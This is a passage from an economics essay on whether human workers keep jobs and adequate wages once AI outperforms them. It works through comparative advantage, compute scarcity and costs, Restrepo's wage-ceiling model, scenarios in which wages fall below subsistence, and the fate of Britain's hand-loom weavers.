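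Walmart also needed workers. By 2008 it employed about 1.4 million people in the United States, so a clerk whose shop closed because of Walmart could apply for a job there. A company that replaces its clerks with AI is unlikely to need nearly as many people to run the AI.

The biggest difference is how many trades the competitor enters at once. Suppose a town has 10,000 workers spread evenly over 20 trades. If a competitor takes over one trade, 500 people have to find work in the other 19, which already employ 9,500 and need to grow by only about 5 percent to absorb them. If AI takes over 15 trades, 7,500 people have to find work in the remaining five, which employ 2,500 and need to become four times as large.

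Cheaper goods would leave residents with more money to spend on the remaining five trades. But people whose pay had fallen would spend less, and few towns would want four times as many hairdressers, however little they charged. If AI is better at all tasks, it can enter every trade, and people keep only the work that would cost more to have AI do.

American factory workers facing Chinese competition had much better options than workers would have if AI entered most occupations at the same time. In 2000 manufacturing provided about 14 percent of private-sector jobs, so most of the economy did not compete directly with Chinese goods. If many factory workers still failed to regain their earnings, workers displaced by AI would probably find it harder to recover.

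### New tasks

New occupations also appear over time, however. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith points out that nobody was a digital media marketer or a dance therapist in 1950. People today do a much wider variety of work than in the past, even though machines have taken over many tasks.

*The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) models this process. In the model, firms can either automate existing tasks or create new ones in which people have a comparative advantage. Automation makes labor cheaper, which gives firms less reason to automate further and more reason to create new tasks. Automation and task creation can therefore stay in balance for a long time. Hendrickson applies similar reasoning to AI and adds that a larger market lets people divide work more finely.

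Suppose a firm can afford only one of two projects. One uses AI to replace 20 workers and costs $400,000 a year in compute. The other is a new service that brings in $1.7 million a year and needs 20 more workers. If each worker costs $60,000 a year, automation saves $800,000 and the new service makes a profit of $500,000, so the firm automates. If the wage falls to $45,000, automation saves only $500,000 and the new service makes a profit of $800,000, so the firm starts the service and hires 20 more people.

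But this assumes that only people can staff the new service. If AI can also do that work for $400,000 a year, the service earns $1.3 million with AI and only $800,000 with people. The firm still creates the new tasks, but it hires people to do them only if the wage falls below $20,000. This objection rests on a belief, described by Smith and common among people who work in AI, that a general AI, with some help from robotics, can learn to do anything a person can.

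In the past, people had a head start on new tasks. A person could learn an unfamiliar job from a few weeks of instruction, while engineers might need years to design a machine for it. A general AI can use the same instructions as the person, and may be able to do the new task on the day someone invents it. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, firms eventually automate every task if capital is cheap enough relative to labor.

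Dividing work into smaller tasks might not help people much either, because it also adds handovers, which give firms a reason to let AI do several steps in a row.

How long people can keep a new task matters as much as how many new tasks there are. Let *n* be the number of new kinds of work that appear each year, *r* the years a person needs to learn one, and *a* the years until AI can do it more cheaply. If *a* is larger than *r*, the number of new kinds of work that trained people are doing at any time is

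*n(a − r)*

If 100 new kinds of work appear each year, people need a year to train for each, and AI catches up six years after each appears, then people have 500 kinds to choose from at any time. If AI catches up in a year and a half, they have only 50, and the economy would have to create new kinds of work ten times as fast to keep the number at 500. If AI catches up in less than a year, they have none, however many new kinds of work appear.

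### Training time and the pace of AI

In the United States, it usually takes two to four years to qualify as a registered nurse and four or five to complete an electrician's apprenticeship. AI can improve a great deal in that time. In 15 months, for example, the best robot systems more than doubled the share of Playground's benchmark tasks they could do reliably. An apprentice electrician who started when those 15 months began would have been less than a third of the way through by the end.

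That comparison makes the apprentice's prospects look worse than they are. A robot that can do a task in a test may still be slower or more expensive than a person, and employers need time to buy machines and reorganize work around them. But the job also has to last long enough for the training to pay for itself. Suppose a two-year course costs $80,000 in fees and lost pay, and leads to a job that pays $20,000 a year more than the student could earn otherwise. The student breaks even after four years in the job, six years after starting the course, and loses money if AI takes over the job sooner.

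Smith worries that comparative advantage could shift back and forth between AI and humans. AI might take over medicine and then, ten years later, become so valuable elsewhere that human doctors are worth hiring again. By then, medical schools would have shrunk, and training new doctors would take many years. Both changes could make economic sense, but doctors who had trained just before the first would lose their careers.

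AI can also disrupt the usual route from one occupation to the next. Many people learn a senior job by doing a junior one, as when a financial analyst becomes a manager. *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths* (Gaur, 2026) models these moves using résumés from LinkedIn and finds that automating one occupation can lead to more automation further up the same career ladder. A plausible explanation is that fewer junior jobs mean fewer experienced candidates for senior ones, so senior staff become more expensive and firms have more reason to automate their work. Becoming a manager might therefore not protect an analyst from automation.

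Young people in Gaur's model adapt by choosing different first jobs, which spreads the gains and losses more evenly in the long run. Autor and colleagues found that new workers also did most of the adjusting after Chinese imports rose. But a student who chooses a career today has to guess which occupations will still need people in ten years. Jobs that take only a few weeks to learn carry less of that risk, though thousands of displaced workers can learn them just as quickly.

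## Limits on the stronger competitor's capacity

Changing occupation helps a worker only if AI stays out of the new one for long enough. Even if AI is better at every task, it might leave some work to people because its capacity is limited. A bakery that can bake only 400 loaves a day leaves some customers for the worse baker across the road. Noah Smith argues that people could still have good jobs alongside superior AI because the supply of compute is similarly limited. How long this limit could protect workers depends on how quickly and cheaply companies can add compute.

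### Customers the larger firm cannot serve

Economists analyze such markets with a model of a dominant firm and a competitive fringe, meaning many small firms that are each too small to affect the price. Suppose customers buy 100 − *p* units a day at a price of *p* dollars. The dominant firm can make a unit for $10. The small firms' costs start at $40, and together they supply *p* − 40 units once the price is above that. If the dominant firm has the capacity to make *K* units and uses all of it, the price settles where purchases equal supply:

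*100 − p = K + (p − 40)*

If the dominant firm can make 40 units, the price is $50, and customers buy 40 units from it and 10 from the small firms. If it can make 60, the price is $40 and the small firms sell nothing, although their products and costs haven't changed.

Whether the dominant firm expands from 40 to 60 depends on what capacity costs. Selling more lowers the price on everything it sells, so at a capacity of 40 another unit brings in about $30 of extra revenue, or $20 after the $10 production cost. If a unit of capacity costs *r* dollars a day, the firm does best with a capacity of 60 − *r*, and the small firms are left with sales of

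*r / 2*

They sell 10 units if capacity costs $20 and only two if it costs $4.

This result assumes a single dominant firm that limits its capacity to keep its price up. Several companies sell AI, and they have less reason to limit theirs. If several rivals could each make the product for $10 and add capacity for $20, they would expand until the price fell to $30, which is too low for any of the small firms. Workers might therefore keep more of their jobs if one company had a monopoly on AI, though they would pay more for everything it made.

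### Too small to be worth fighting

A large firm may let a small one keep its customers even when it has the capacity to serve them. *Judo Economics* (Gelman and Salop, 1983) models a small firm that charges less than a large one but limits how many customers it can serve. The large firm could win those customers back only by cutting its price for everyone.

Suppose a gym has 1,000 members who each pay $50 a month and cost $10 to serve, for a monthly profit of $40,000. A small gym opens with room for 100 people and charges $45. If the large gym matches that price and everyone stays, its profit falls to $35,000. If it keeps its price at $50 and loses 100 members, it makes $36,000, so it doesn't match. But if the small gym had room for 200, keeping the price at $50 would leave a profit of only $32,000, and the large gym would match. The small gym is safe from a price match as long as it has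 room for fewer than 125 members.

A translator is small in the same way, because one person can translate only so many pages a day, and no AI company would cut its prices to win back a single translator's clients. But the strategy works only for a seller who charges less than the large firm, so it can't help a translator who charges $200 for what AI does for $1. An AI company could also offer a discount only to the clients who were leaving. Nor can being small protect a whole occupation. One small gym is no threat to a large one, but ten of them would have room for all its members.

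### Why large companies pass up profitable markets

Large firms often stay out of markets where they could probably beat the existing sellers. Over ten months, Amazon started selling only 3 percent of the products in Zhu and Liu's study, and Walmart was still absent from more than half of the counties in Jia's study in 1997.

A stronger company may leave some markets to weaker competitors because its managers have limited time. The economist Edith Penrose argued in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) that this restricts how fast a company can grow, because new managers have to work alongside experienced ones before they can run much themselves. A company may also be unable to raise the money for every profitable project. Even if it can, it may make more by using its staff elsewhere. For example, a team that could earn $200,000 a year in a small town's market might earn $2 million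 in a city's.

AI that can be copied would weaken the first limit most. Once a company has an AI that can run a small business, it can copy that AI and all its knowledge without years of training. A market worth $50,000 a year is too small to justify an executive's time, but it could be worth entering if no executive had to be involved.

Money still limits how many copies of an AI can run, because every copy needs chips. According to *AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. The supply of compute is also limited, and a chip that is busy with one copy can't run another, so using AI for one task can mean giving up a more valuable one.

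### The doctor and the gigaflop

Smith begins *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* with a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but has better uses for his time, then applies the same reasoning to AI. In the example, a gigaflop of compute (a unit of computing capacity) can produce $1,000 of value if the AI works as a doctor for a one-hour appointment, while a human doctor produces only $200 in that hour. But the same gigaflop could produce $2,000 if the AI worked as an electrical engineer, so using it for the appointment would mean giving up $2,000 to get $1,000. The AI therefore does the engineering and the human sees the patient, for a total of $2,200.

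Smith's argument concerns the strong case, in which AI is better than people at all tasks. When he reposted it in 2026, he added that many readers had mistaken it for a promise that people would always have good jobs. He had argued only that they might, and that one reason would be a constraint that applies to AI but not to people. His examples were limits on compute and restrictions on the energy and land that data centers can use, and he thinks the two amount to the same thing.

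The example can also show how scarce compute would have to be. If a gigaflop costs *c* dollars, a patient who uses AI is better off by 1,000 − *c*. With a human doctor who charges *w*, the patient is better off by 200 − *w*. The patient chooses the human only if

*c > 800 + w*

A doctor who charges $100 gets the work only if compute costs more than $900 a gigaflop. If compute costs less than $800, the doctor could not get the work even by working for free.

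In Smith's example, a gigaflop of compute has an opportunity cost of $2,000 only while engineering work of that value remains. Suppose there are four engineering jobs, each needing one gigaflop, worth $2,000, $1,600, $1,200 and $600. The first three gigaflops go to engineering. A fourth would add $600 there but $800 in medicine, because AI would produce $1,000 in place of the human doctor's $200. The doctor therefore loses the appointment once a fourth gigaflop is available, even though the AI has not improved at medicine.

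### How fast the supply is growing

The supply of compute is growing very quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That was slower than the roughly sixfold growth of 2023. Epoch AI also found signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

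The capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, has grown even faster than computing capacity. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined chip sales with an index of how well chips run AI models. By this measure, capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Estimates based on computing power alone would therefore miss much of the growth in the supply of AI labor.

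AI capacity is still small compared with the human workforce, at least for the best models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once using leading models. Because agents can work around the clock, they could put in as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. The world has roughly 3.6 billion workers, so plenty of work would remain.

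But if that capacity then tripled every year, it would match the whole human workforce in about one and a half to three years. With models that need less compute, the same chips could run almost 2 billion agents, which together could work more hours than everyone now employed.

Hours are a crude measure because an agent might do a week's work in an hour or spend the hour on something useless. Agents also need robots for physical work such as bricklaying, and someone has to build those robots, so the limit on that work should last longer.

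### Demand for compute has grown too

Demand for AI has so far kept chips scarce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that the world's capacity to run a model of a given size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the best available indicators suggested that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, was growing about tenfold. Epoch AI expected the price of using large models to rise, and thought companies might reserve the largest ones for their most productive uses, such as coding. Anthropic had already reduced its customers' quotas at busy times. In November, Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) still described demand for chips as exceeding supply.

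So far this is what Smith's argument predicts. But in his example, the patient who can't get the AI goes to a human doctor. Epoch AI expects everyday users who can't afford the largest models to switch to smaller ones, which are improving fast enough to match today's best models soon. Suppose a small model can handle the appointment with a hundredth of a gigaflop. Even if a gigaflop costs $2,000, the appointment uses only $20 of compute, so the patient uses the small model instead of the human doctor even during a severe compute shortage.

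Companies also use a lot of compute for tasks that aren't very valuable. Epoch AI thinks Google is probably the world's largest producer of tokens because of the free summaries it shows with search results. If a compute shortage were limiting AI to its most valuable uses, these summaries would probably be among the first to be cut.

### What AI work costs

The price of AI work is a more direct test of how long the human doctor's protection might last. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model could do it for 0.04 cents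 a question.

If the compute for Smith's appointment cost $2,000 and became cheaper at that rate, it would fall below $800 in about four months. Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, and Roodman and Bye estimate that the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. At that slower rate, the doctor would have about seven months before the compute cost fell below $800.

The cost of using AI probably falls more slowly for real work than for test questions. A clinic using AI, for example, would also have to pay for failed attempts, for checks and for somebody to deal with complaints. Investors willing to lose money for a while may have funded some of the price cuts. The best models at any given time have also become more expensive to run, because they do more computation for each answer.

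Thompson and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that AI would still cost many times more than people for a wide range of tasks. They cite a study of tasks that computer-vision systems could already do. It estimated that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. How long people keep this advantage depends heavily on how fast the cost of AI falls. If AI costs 1,000 times too much for some task, closing the gap takes ten years if its cost halves every year, but less than three if its cost falls 13-fold every year.

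### Chip factories and electricity

The growth of compute could slow. Smith's argument depends on the kind of limit that a constraint on chip production would create, because people do not need AI chips to work. He cites Rock's Law, an observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Higher factory costs alone do not make compute more expensive, because a factory that costs twice as much may make chips that do far more than twice the work.

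Chip makers have had trouble keeping up with demand. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) identifies the main bottleneck as high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies AI chips with data. It adds that slow data center construction could delay the use of existing chips.

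Such bottlenecks can ease quickly. Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Epoch AI. The new chips were also more powerful, so the total computing power it shipped doubled.

Physical limits on chips may be a more lasting obstacle. Thompson and colleagues show that the price of a given amount of microprocessor performance fell by 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. The smallest parts of a chip are now approaching the size of atoms. The specialized chips that run AI have kept improving for longer, but they eventually face the same limits.

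Even if chips stopped improving, better algorithms could get more work out of them. Thompson and colleagues report that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms helped language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have. More efficient hardware contributed a 45-fold gain. They expect algorithms to reach limits eventually, but a shortage of chips gives AI companies a strong reason to look for the remaining improvements.

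Limited electricity has not stopped AI's expansion yet. Epoch AI reports that AI draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, and that the record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. An electricity shortage would limit AI's capacity, but it would also hurt workers, who need electricity at home.

### When abundance raises the price of compute

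Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that no amount of compute could make comparative advantage irrelevant, though technologists often tell him that cheap enough compute will. More AI makes society richer, and a richer society spends more on the most valuable things AI can do, which raises the opportunity cost of using AI for anything else.

He is right that better AI does not by itself lower this opportunity cost. Suppose AI becomes ten times as efficient at everything, so that a gigaflop can handle ten appointments or ten engineering jobs. Each appointment still means giving up one engineering job, just as Adam still gave up 4 carrots for each banana after his output rose tenfold. As long as another engineering job is worth $2,000, the human doctor keeps the patient. But AI can now do ten times as many engineering jobs, so their price will probably fall unless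 people want about ten times as much engineering as before.

*Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) provides a rough check on whether demand grows that fast. The title refers to the economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. Google processed 330 times as many tokens in 2026 as two years earlier, but prices fell almost as fast. Abundance increased the use of AI, as Smith expected. But the doctor keeps a niche only if the least valuable use of compute remains worth a lot, and falling prices suggest that people are moving on to less valuable uses.

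AI research might be an exception, because it could use almost any amount of compute. Epoch AI reported in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had been doubling roughly every month. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If AI companies kept outbidding everyone else, compute could remain too expensive for medical appointments. But much of their research is meant to make AI do more with the same chips, which would make the appointments cheaper.

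High prices also encourage companies to build more computing capacity. Suppose an extra gigaflop costs $300 for the hour, including its share of the chips, the building and the electricity. If it earns $2,000, its owner makes $1,700 in profit, so investors keep adding capacity and the price falls toward $300. The doctor can't compete once the price drops below $800.

Smith's reply therefore succeeds if the opportunity cost of compute stays far enough above the cost of adding capacity for as long as the worker needs the job. That could happen if demand kept growing faster than new capacity could be built, or if a monopoly or a law limited construction. The doctor's job would also be safe if adding capacity became very expensive, say $1,000 a gigaflop, because nobody would then build more to do $1,000 appointments. In each case, the amount the doctor could charge would depend on the price of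 compute.

Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens outran supply in 2026, but demand can hardly keep growing at that rate for long. Tenfold growth every year for ten years would multiply the number of tokens by 10 billion, and nobody could pay for that many unless each one became almost free.

Even a temporary chip shortage could help workers by giving them some warning before their pay changes. In Restrepo's model, as Thompson and colleagues describe it, wages change gradually if the supply of compute limits automation, and abruptly if AI's capabilities do. But chip capacity is growing 2.5-fold a year, so workers might not have long to act on the warning.

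## What the remaining work pays

Scarce compute can keep people in work, as it does the human doctor in Smith's example, but it also limits what they can charge. Restrepo models the long-run effect of this limit if AI can do all paid work. In his model, people still earn wages, and the average wage is higher than in an economy without AI, but workers' share of national income shrinks toward zero. Other economists doubt the result about average wages, and even if it is right, some workers might not earn enough to live on.

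### A ceiling set by the price of compute

Restrepo assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning that some finite amount of compute can do any kind of work that people do, including physical work. Restrepo also assumes that the supply of compute is limited at any moment but grows without end. Even under these assumptions, replacing a particular worker may take too much compute to be worthwhile.

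Where people and AI do the same work, the wage settles at the cost of the compute needed to replace the worker. Suppose AI needs two hours on a rented chip to do what a proofreader does in one hour, and the chip costs $3 an hour. Replacing an hour of her work then costs $6. If she asks for $7, her employer rents the chip. If she asks for $5, firms paying $6 for AI proofreading try to hire her instead, and they bid her wage up to $6.

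Most people can do several kinds of work, and the kind that takes the most compute to replace sets their wage ceiling. Restrepo calls this amount of compute the worker's "compute-equivalent units". A nurse might keep records, which would take AI a tenth of a chip-hour for each hour of the nurse's time, and wash and lift patients, which would take it four. At $3 a chip-hour, the nurse's wage ceiling is 30 cents an hour for keeping records and $12 an hour for washing and lifting patients, so the nurse can earn more by leaving the records to AI.

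The ceiling falls whenever AI gets cheaper. Roodman and Bye measured a 13-fold fall in price per year, and at that rate the proofreader's $6 would drop to 46 cents within a year. In Restrepo's model the fall eventually stops, because he assumes that the compute needed for each kind of work settles at some amount above zero. His results describe where wages end up, and workers could face years of falling pay before then.

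A similar ceiling on pay applies when AI can do only some tasks. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which AI can replace some workers, such as translators and routine coders. Their pay depends on the price of AI, however many of them it has displaced. They all stay employed, but they earn less as AI improves. Pay for doctors, teachers and others whom AI can't replace rises in line with the economy, and pay for the engineers who build AI rises faster. If one company monopolizes AI, the replaceable workers lose less, but the economy produces less.

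### Why AI would not leave whole trades to people

Ricardo's theory seems to offer a way around the ceiling on pay. If AI concentrated on engineering and left all deliveries to people, drivers would face no competition from AI, and their pay could rise as the economy grew.

Restrepo explains why this would not last. The number of drivers is roughly fixed, while compute keeps growing. Suppose drivers can supply 1 million hours of deliveries a day, and the economy grows until customers want 50 million. If AI made no deliveries, the price of deliveries would rise until it was worth moving some compute from engineering to driving. AI would then supply the other 49 million hours, and human drivers would earn only what it costs to have AI drive.

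He adds that comparative advantage does not require both partners to specialize completely. In Ricardo's example, at least one of the two countries specializes, but a large enough country makes both goods, and its own costs then set the price. Adam was in this position when he wanted more bananas than Betty could grow.

Making deliveries, producing energy and advancing science are examples of what Restrepo calls bottleneck work. The economy can't keep growing unless the amount of such work grows too, or its price rises without limit. AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, though people may do some of it as well. With supplementary work, the economy can keep growing while the amount stays the same and the price stays modest. Restrepo suggests that customer support, design, the work of judges and academic economics might be supplementary. People may keep some of this work entirely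 to themselves.

### Work that AI leaves alone

Having a kind of work to themselves sounds ideal for people, but in Restrepo's model such work always pays less than the ceiling.

A hypothetical town has 50 tour guides, and AI could lead tours there for $6 an hour. Visitors would pay $20 for the first few hours of tours each day, but only $4 for the last hour the 50 guides can offer. The guides compete for customers, so they all charge $4. Nobody uses AI, because nobody would pay $6 for one more hour. If 30 guides left town, the last hour might be worth $9 to visitors. The remaining guides could then raise their price, but only to $6, because AI tours become worth running at that price.

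The guides' work isn't automated because there are so many guides that their labor is cheap. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, presents it as a prediction that most jobs will survive in this way, but Restrepo, the economist, calls it only an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated. Even if he is right, jobs that nobody bothers to automate are unlikely to pay well.

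### A small share of a large economy

Before AGI, people and machines make each other more productive, as a driver and a truck do. Once AI can do all bottleneck work, human work just adds to what compute produces. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, total output is

*Y = A(Q + H)*

Here *Q* is the supply of compute, *H* is all human work measured in the compute needed to replace it, and *A* is what one unit of compute produces. More compute raises output but leaves wages where they were. The labor share is

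*H / (Q + H)*

If replacing one person takes 10¹⁶ operations per second, the bottom of the range Restrepo gives for the computing power of a human brain, the work of 8 billion people is equivalent to 8 × 10²⁵ operations per second. If machines can perform 10²⁸, the labor share is just under 0.8 percent. It would be lower if some people did work that AI doesn't do, since that work pays less than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them.

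Restrepo puts the economy's current computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second, citing an estimate for 2023. Reaching 10²⁸ would take a ten-million-fold increase, or about 18 years of growth at 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for chip sales. The result is also sensitive to the estimate for the brain. At 10¹⁸ operations per second, the top of the range, the labor share could still be as high as 44 percent. And the brain is only a rough guide, because AI might need far more or far fewer operations than a person to do the same job. (Lichtenberg mistakenly gives 10¹⁸ as the figure for all human brains combined, which would make the labor share look billions of times smaller.)

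A tiny share of national income can still be a good income for workers if the economy is large enough. If workers receive 60 percent of national income today and later receive 0.8 percent of an income 100 times as large, their total pay rises by a third.

### Three claims about wages

Optimists about AI and work may be claiming that wages will stay above zero, that average wages will be higher than before AGI, or that wages will be enough to live on.

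The claim that wages stay above zero is the easiest to defend, because any work a person does saves some compute. It can fail if explaining and checking the work costs more than having AI do it, as with the transcribed pages. Restrepo's model leaves out these costs. Even if the claim holds, wages could be very low. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, points out that a job can always be created for someone who will accept a low enough wage.

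Restrepo supports the claim about average wages with a thought experiment. If a representative 1 percent of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked the way people did before, they would produce as much as they used to. But a competitive economy already allocates work so that no such move would increase total output. These workers must therefore add at least that much where they are, and in the model they earn what they add.

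This argument covers workers' total pay, so some could lose as long as others gained more. It also compares an economy with AGI to one with no compute at all. Suppose office workers each produce $30,000 a year with pen and paper and $60,000 with today's computers. The argument guarantees them an average of only $30,000. For these reasons, Thompson and colleagues argue that moving from today's partial automation to full automation might not benefit workers. They cite Autor and Thompson's finding that wages fall when automation mostly takes over workers' most expert tasks.

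Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show how much pay could fall from its present level. In their model, the one Smith summarized, AI gradually becomes able to do more complex tasks. This displaces workers, but it also encourages investment in machines, which makes people more valuable in the tasks that remain. The effect on wages depends on whether automation or investment moves faster. The table shows their four simulations.

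| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2 percent a year |
| AGI in 20 years | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| AGI in 5 years | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, then the harder ones slowly | Collapse, then begin to recover around year 9 |

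After AGI, output in this model grows by 18 percent a year while wages stay flat. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, the wage starts at about 1.4 and ends at 0.5, a fall of nearly two thirds. Workers in the model would also earn 0.5 if there were no machines, so Restrepo's guarantee holds exactly even though workers lose most of their earlier wage.

These simulations are illustrations, not forecasts. Korinek and Suh took the 5 and 20 years from a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. The recovery after a burst of automation depends on a long tail of tasks that AI still can't do, so there is no reason to expect it if AI is better at everything.

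### Pay during the transition

Wages could behave quite differently on the way to AGI. When the pace of improvement in AI's abilities limits automation, Restrepo expects workers whose tasks AI cannot yet do to earn a large premium for a time. Lichtenberg compares this to the building trades, where workers on data center projects earn about $81,800 a year, roughly 32 percent more than those on other projects. In Restrepo's model, the premium disappears when AI learns the last of a worker's tasks, and pay drops at once to the cost of the compute needed to do the same work.

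The transition could also stall. Thompson and colleagues argue that if AI gets cheaper only slowly, investors may find it unprofitable to keep adding compute, and the economy's stock of it could level off. Restrepo's second premise would then be false, and the labor share would stop shrinking.

### Whether wages could fall below subsistence

The main argument that AI could push wages below subsistence is that some inputs are hard to expand. Restrepo's guarantee assumes that doubling compute and labor doubles output. Thompson and colleagues reply that a shortage of something like rare earth minerals could prevent this, because no amount of work can make more of them. They add that even if output doubles, people may not be twice as well off. People want only so much of some goods, and others, such as the best house in town, are valuable because few people can have them.

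Restrepo accepts that scarce inputs would undermine his guarantee, since workers in the zone without AGI would have to compete for them with the rest of the economy. He expects the damage to be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. But when Korinek and Suh add a fixed input that receives a tenth of national income, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual.

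Barnett's argument also covers inputs that people can expand, but only slowly. Suppose output depends equally on labor, *L*, and on physical capital such as factories and railways, *K*, so that wages are proportional to

*√(K / L)*

If AI has the same effect as multiplying the number of workers by 100, while physical capital only quadruples, each worker has a twenty-fifth as much capital. The wage falls to a fifth of its earlier level. Technology would have to make the whole economy five times as productive to restore the wage.

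Barnett thinks technological progress could plausibly keep wages from falling for many years, because AI would also speed up research and construction. But he expects progress to run out eventually. If productivity grew only 1 percent a year, after 30,000 years it would have multiplied by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slowed, the number of AI workers would keep growing while land and other fixed inputs did not, and wages would fall.

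When wages fall below subsistence in an economy without AI, people die, workers become scarcer, and wages recover. AI that can replace people removes this lower limit on wages, because the labor supply no longer depends on keeping people alive. Wages could then fall to the cost of running the AI, which may be less than the cost of a person's food.

In January 2025 Barnett put the chance of wages crashing below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He calls both figures guesses. He thinks technology is still far from its ultimate limits, so those limits can hardly explain the 20-year figure. That figure must rest mainly on physical capital failing to keep up with AI, and this failure is much less certain if AI can help build factories.

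People could live well on very low wages if they had other income. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, partly through income from investments. But many people have few investments. Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, has said that 40 percent of Americans have no meaningful exposure to capital markets (cited in Lichtenberg).

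They would depend on the government or charity, and Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI might gain overwhelming political power. Those owners might then pay workers less than they add to output, which would violate another of Restrepo's assumptions.

### What hand-loom weavers earned

The studies of shops and factories recorded closures, sales and jobs, but not what the owners of surviving businesses earned. Jia's estimate of how many stores would stay open without recovering their setup costs is only indirect evidence of those earnings.

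Britain's hand-loom weavers are better documented. Most wove cotton at home or in small workshops, and people described them as selling their cloth rather than their labor. This makes them a fairly good example of small producers who kept working after a stronger competitor arrived.

Automation at first made weavers prosperous. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and only 300 by about 1795. Weavers were needed to turn all the cheap yarn into cloth, and by some accounts a weaver in the 1780s and 1790s could earn 40 shillings for a four-day week. Like Gans and Goldfarb's lawyer, weavers gained when a machine took over the step before theirs.

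Then the power loom took over weaving itself. In the first decade of the 1800s it was hardly faster than a hand loom. By the mid-1820s a boy tending two power looms could produce up to 15 times as much cloth as a weaver at home.

Average pay for hand-loom weavers fell from 20 shillings a week in 1806 to about 8 in 1820 and 6 in 1830. Acemoglu and Johnson adjust for prices using an index by the economic historian Robert Allen and find that real pay had fallen by more than half by 1820. The table shows the number of weavers and what one family of six near Colne, in Lancashire, could earn. The last column shows what the family had left for food and clothing after loom repairs, rent and similar costs.

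| | Hand-loom weavers | Family's weekly earnings (shillings) | Left for food and clothing (shillings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1813–14 | 212,000 | 52.0 | 46.8 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 23.3 | 18.1 |
| 1825 | 240,000 | 19.1 | 13.9 |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 14.8 | 10.6 |
| 1833 | 213,000 | 12.0 | 7.8 |

The family's earnings fell by 77 percent, but the money left for food and clothing fell by 83 percent because its other costs barely changed. Prices fell after about 1815, so the family's real loss was somewhat smaller. But weavers were probably working much longer by the 1830s, perhaps 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week.

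There were 108,000 hand-loom weavers in 1788 and more than twice as many in 1831, even though their pay had been falling for 25 years. Job counts alone would therefore have shown no crisis before the 1830s. The number of weavers then fell to 135,000 in 1839, 40,000 in 1850 and 3,000 in 1862. For a generation, weavers kept their niche by accepting lower pay, much as the comparative-advantage argument predicts.

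The power loom can't explain all of the fall in pay. By 1820, hand-loom pay had already fallen by more than half, but Britain had only about 14,000 power looms. Rates for weaving muslin in Bolton had been declining since about 1800. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, so thousands of people had crowded into it. At first, then, the weavers may have been like the 50 tour guides, who were so numerous that their pay stayed below the cost of using machines. By 1833 there were at least 100,000 power looms, and the falling cost of machine weaving pushed pay down further.

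### Why so many weavers stayed

Historians disagree about how much choice the weavers had. David Landes thought they kept weaving out of stubborn independence. At home they decided when to work and could talk or sing while they worked, while a factory controlled their whole day. But Acemoglu and Johnson think there were also few other jobs. Cotton factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820, and their owners preferred to hire women and children, who were cheaper. Duncan Bythell, who wrote a history of the weavers, found that few left the trade until factory work expanded in the 1820s.

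Hand-loom weaving was harder to leave because it was concentrated in one region, where no neighboring trade could have taken in so many workers. The Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’* estimates that about 60,000 of the 150,000 people in east Lancashire were hand-loom weavers in the mid-1820s.

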